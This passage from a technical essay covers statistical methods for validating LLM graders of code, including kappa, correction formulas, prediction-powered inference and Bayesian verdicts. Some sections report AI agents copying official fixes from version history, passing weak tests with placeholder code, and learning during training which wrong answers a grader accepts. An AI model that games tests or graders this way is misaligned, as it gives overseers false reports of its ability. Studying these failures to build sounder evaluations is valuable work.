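| Measure | 8.5% of wrong and 24% of correct patches | 8.5% and 24% of all patches |
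|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tests | 83.8% | 67.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Apparent false acceptance rate | 21% | 37% |
| Apparent false rejection rate | 10% | 25% |

The grader makes no mistakes, but on the second reading its kappa is barely higher than a mediocre grader's would be if the labels were perfect. Most of its apparent false acceptances are correct patches that strict tests rejected.

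If the grader's errors and the tests' errors are unrelated once true correctness is fixed, the product rule used earlier for reasoning and final answers applies here too. The grader's measured correlation is then its true correlation multiplied by the tests' correlation with the truth, so it cannot exceed the tests' correlation, which is 0.68 on the first reading. A grader with a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a true correlation of about 0.73.

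The grader's errors may well be related to the test suite's, though. Both can favour patches that look like the official fix, and their agreement can then exceed this limit.

People can correct the labels by reading the cases where the grader and the tests disagree, as Guan and colleagues did with SWE-Judge. But a review limited to these cases can only improve the grader's measured performance, because it excludes wrong patches that both the grader and the tests accepted. The same reviewers should also read a random sample of the cases where the grader and the tests agree.

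Public benchmarks can also make a grader look better than it will be on new code. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix or details of the task text for some problems. A grader that has memorized the fix has a reference solution that it won't have for a company's private code. Memorization helped Opus little in the study by Shen and colleagues, but it might help other graders more.

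### Correct for what purpose?

Tests and graders can also disagree because they apply different standards. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, judge a patch by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and criteria. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" gets a score of zero.

One task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to a C++ program and print every warning through it. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. This doesn't change the program's output, so the patch would pass ordinary tests. It still fails a blocker, because if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` writes, the first line of a warning would go to one place and the rest to another. A grader should therefore accept the patch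 if asked whether it is functionally correct, but reject it if asked whether it should be merged. If a grader is asked for one of these judgments and scored against labels for the other, some of its correct answers will be counted as errors.

FrontierCode is a reasonable standard for judging whether a patch could be merged, but its verdicts depend partly on language models. Lu and colleagues use one model to judge code quality on some criteria and another to adapt the tests to a patch's function names and error messages. Comparing a new grader with FrontierCode therefore partly means comparing it with another language-model grader.

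A label may also describe the ability of the model that wrote the code, rather than whether the code is correct. According to VentureBeat, two Claude Opus models copied the official fix from the project's version history in more than 12% of the reviewed SWE-Bench Pro attempts. The copied code is correct, so a grader that judges code should accept it, but someone measuring how well the models program should exclude those attempts.

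### Why raw agreement misleads

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) had language models write code for predicting risks, such as a child's risk of another referral to child protection services, and explain what the code did. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses without running the code, checking among other things whether each explanation described the code accurately. For 105 responses by newer models, it marked every explanation accurate. One of the two authors labelled the same responses and found three inaccurate explanations. The grader therefore agreed with the author on 97% of the responses but missed all three inaccurate explanations.

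A grader that always says yes can have high raw agreement, but its Cohen's kappa is 0. On another question, whether the code estimated the right quantity, agreement was only two points higher, at 104 out of 105, but kappa was 0.95.

A kappa of 0 doesn't prove that the grader can't detect inaccurate explanations, because there were only three of them, and the 95% interval for its false acceptance rate runs from 29% to 100%. On responses from older models, the same grader had kappas of 0.84 to 1 for this question. Zhang and Coston also collected 45 responses that used unusual methods or were difficult to score, and the grader agreed with the author on 43 of them, with a kappa of 0.65.

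When false acceptances are rare, the best way to measure them is to collect difficult or faulty outputs on purpose. Overall agreement on such a sample doesn't describe ordinary use, because it depends on how many faulty outputs the researcher included. The rates of false acceptance and false rejection depend less on that number, provided that the faults resemble those that occur in practice. The experiments with GPT-4-turbo showed that inserted bugs often differ from real ones.

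### Correcting a pass rate

With good estimates of how often the grader accepts correct answers (s) and wrong ones (f), a researcher can work back from the observed acceptance rate q to the true accuracy:

$$\hat p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

We can estimate true accuracy from the grader's acceptance rate if we know the share of correct answers it accepts (s) and the share of wrong answers it accepts (f). With s = 0.72 and f = 0.50, an acceptance rate of 58.8% implies an accuracy of 40%. But if f is actually 0.55, the accuracy is 22%, and if f is 0.45, it is 51%. Estimating f to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 384 wrong answers with reliable labels, far more than most validation sets have.

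Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. They add an interval that covers both sources of chance error, the graded answers and the labelled ones. For n graded answers, with $m_0$ wrong and $m_1$ correct answers in the labelled set, the variance is approximately

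$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-p)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+p^2\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}.$$

Grading more answers shrinks only the first term, and shrinking the other two requires more labels. All three grow as s and f get closer.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its observed acceptance rate is 30%, which is what a system that gets everything wrong would receive. The corrected accuracy is therefore 0, and the interval is cut off at 0. Even with that cut, their formula gives a width of about 13 points for 200 labels split evenly between correct and wrong answers. For a system that is right half the time, the same grader needs about 640 labels for a 10-point interval. Labelling a random sample of the system's answers,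 without a grader, would need about 384.

Lee and colleagues work out when the grader is worth using by comparing the correction with human labels alone, for a given number of labels and an unlimited number of graded answers. The grader helps most when the system being graded has 50% accuracy. Even then, if the grader's two error rates are equal, s − f has to exceed about 0.71 before the correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

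### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels differently. People label a random sample of the answers, and the grader marks both the sample and all the others. The estimate starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

$$\hat p=\bar y_L+\lambda\,(\bar x_U-\bar x_L).$$

Here $\bar y_L$ is the share of correct answers in the labelled sample, $\bar x_L$ is the share of that sample the grader accepts, and $\bar x_U$ is the share of the remaining answers it accepts. Suppose 39% of 200 labelled answers are correct, and the grader accepts 60% of the 200 but only 58.8% of the other 1,000. The labelled answers look slightly better than the rest, so the estimate should be a little below 39%. The original method, which uses λ = 1, gives 37.8%.

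A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. For a grader with s = 0.72 and f = 0.50, the best λ here is about 0.18, which gives 38.8%. If the grader's verdicts were random, λ would be 0 and only the human labels would count.

The next table compares the methods for a system with a true accuracy of 40%, using 200 random labels and 1,000 further graded answers. Each figure is the approximate margin of error (±) in percentage points.

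| Method | Weak grader (s = 0.72, f = 0.50) | Strong grader (s = 0.95, f = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Correction formula | 33 | 4.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| PPI++ | 6.7 | 3.9 |

With the weak grader and 200 good labels, the correction formula gives an interval from 7% to 73%, and PPI++ does little better than ignoring the grader. With the strong grader, PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as about 600 human labels would. The ranking of the methods fits a large-sample result from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), who prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the correction formula, and that with the best λ no other method can improve on it for yes/no verdicts.

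Arawjo (2026) offers a rule of thumb in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, based on the squared correlation between grader and human labels. Under this rule, a grader is worthwhile if the value is about 0.4 or higher and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The weak grader in the table has a value of 0.05 and the strong one 0.80. Claude Opus 4.8 has a value of about 0.36 on the harder Olympiad problems in *Beyond the Verdict*, just below the threshold for a worthwhile grader.

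Prediction-powered inference also has a drawback, because it requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under study. Suppose the labelled answers come from an older system with 60% accuracy, and the weak grader accepts 63.2% of them. If the new system has 40% accuracy and the grader accepts 58.8% of its answers, the method with λ = 1 estimates its accuracy as 60 + 58.8 − 63.2, or 55.6%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula because it still gives 40%, as long as the grader's error rates are the same for both systems.

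### Comparing two systems

A grader's error rates often differ between the systems it grades. When they do, correcting every system's scores with the same error rates can make a comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Mistral Large was the grader. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

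| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and correcting both models with the same error rates nearly tripled the apparent gap. The grader's s − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could hardly distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but it required twice as much labelling and left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the difference.

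Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each system and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to apply the same error rates to both systems, but a small one is weaker evidence that doing so is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still made Qwen appear clearly better when the two models were practically equal.

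High agreement with human raters doesn't make it safe to compare raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations, for many agreement measures on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A precise grader's scores have little random noise, so even a slight tendency to favour one system can look statistically significant. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, the researchers combine several graders, keep a separate validation set and have two people rate a random subset. Their grader reaches "substantial agreement", but its raw scores still produce a statistically significant but false finding.

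Arawjo advises never running significance tests on raw grader scores. The accompanying software applies prediction-powered versions of nine common tests and does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, which is only the minimum for the method to work at all. For a system with 40% accuracy, an estimate from 15 labels alone has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way.

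Fiedler recommends reporting whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method, along with the number of labels, their source and whether the systems shared them. The grader's two error rates should also be reported with intervals, and with an explanation of which kinds of chance variation each interval covers. An interval that reflects only the number of graded answers can be very narrow and centred on the wrong value. If s − f is small or differs between systems, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result.

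### Deciding about a single answer

Someone who has to accept or reject one program needs a different number, the chance that this program is correct given the grader's verdict. Bayes' rule gives it:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}.$$

It depends as much on p, the share of correct answers before grading, as on the grader. Here are the results for s = 0.72 and f = 0.50.

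| Share of answers that are correct | Chance that an accepted answer is correct | Chance that a rejected answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49% | 27% |
| 90% | 93% | 83% |

An accepted answer is about as likely to be wrong as right if its author is weak, and probably correct if its author is strong. The strong author's accepted answers are probably correct mainly because most of that author's answers are correct before any grading. Throwing out the strong author's rejected answers would be a poor policy, because five out of six of them are correct.

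The grader's contribution is easier to see in odds, the chance that an answer is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. An acceptance multiplies the odds by s/f, which is only 1.44 for this grader. Raising the chance that an answer is correct from 40% to 95% would take an s/f of 28.5, so a grader that accepts 72% of correct answers could accept no more than 2.5% of wrong ones. GPT-4o came close to that on HumanEval with the shortest prompt, but only when the wrong answers were made by inserting bugs.

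When a grader scores on a scale, each score has its own likelihood ratio. In Payoungkhamdee and colleagues' results for maths programs, the ratio is 58 for a score of 4, about 5 for a 3 and about 0.5 for a 2. If 40% of answers are right beforehand, the chance that an answer is right becomes 97% after a 4, 78% after a 3 and 24% after a 2. Treating a 3 as either "nearly correct" or a plain rejection would lose information.

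These calculations need values of s, f and p for answers like the one being graded. On a hard task, p is lower than the benchmark average and f is probably higher, so an accepted answer is less likely to be correct. A second verdict from the same grader doesn't justify multiplying the odds again, because it may repeat the first, as Opus's did in the study by Shen and colleagues.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts an interval around each score using conformal prediction, which measures how far a grader's scores usually lie from human ratings on labelled examples. In its simplest form, if 90% of past scores were within one point of the human rating, a new score of 3 gets the interval from 2 to 4. The paper applies nine variants to summaries and reasoning, with G-Eval and SocREval as the grading methods, and sensibly suggests sending answers with wide intervals to a person.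 But the 90% is an average over many answers, so it can be much lower for an unusual kind of program. The intervals also predict the human rating rather than whether the program is correct, and people may give a high rating to a program with a small bug.

### Answers selected or trained for their scores

All these methods assume that the answers under study resemble the labelled ones. Selecting answers with the grader breaks that assumption. Suppose a system writes programs until the weak grader accepts one, then submits it. If 40% of the programs it writes are correct, about 49% of the submitted ones will be, by the calculation above. But the grader accepts every submitted program, so q = 1, and the correction formula with the old error rates gives an accuracy of 227%.

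That result is at least obviously impossible. The grader accepts every selected answer, right or wrong, so among those answers s and f are both 1 and its verdict adds no information. The same problem is harder to notice with scores on a scale, because the selected answers merely have unusually high scores.

Selecting from more attempts gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. Take a task that the system can't solve and a good grader that accepts only 2% of wrong programs. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 wrong programs is

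$$1-0.98^{100}\approx0.87.$$

Errors on the same task are seldom independent, so the real figure may be lower for some tasks and close to 1 for others. Either way, researchers can learn little about the best-scoring attempt of a hundred from a false acceptance rate measured on single attempts. To report the accuracy of such a system, they have to label a fresh sample of its final answers.

Training on a grader's scores is a stronger form of selection, because the model can learn which wrong answers the grader accepts. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 40% during training, but the grader's false acceptance rate on its answers rises from 50% to 70%. The share of answers the grader accepts then rises from 58.8% to 70.8%, which looks like progress. Applying the correction formula with the old error rates is even more misleading, because it gives an estimated accuracy of about 95%.

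Tests can fail in the same way. VentureBeat's account of the Datacurve audit mentions agents that passed SWE-Bench Pro's weaker tests with placeholder code in place of a feature. Lu and colleagues tried to find such gaps in FrontierCode before using it. Each task's author had to act as a lazy or hostile programmer and try to get a passing score with a wrong solution, and Cognition's coding agent Devin looked for further tricks. The author also wrote a valid solution unlike the official one, to check that the criteria didn't reject it. Both checks would suit a language-model grader just as well, though a model in training may find tricks that the author and Devin missed.

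Labels collected before training therefore go out of date as the model changes. New labels should come from people or tests that play no part in training or selection, because the model would be optimized to pass any check used there. A second grader is a weaker safeguard. If it shares many of the first grader's errors, as Haiku did with Opus, it would probably accept much of the wrong code that a model learns to produce to satisfy the first.
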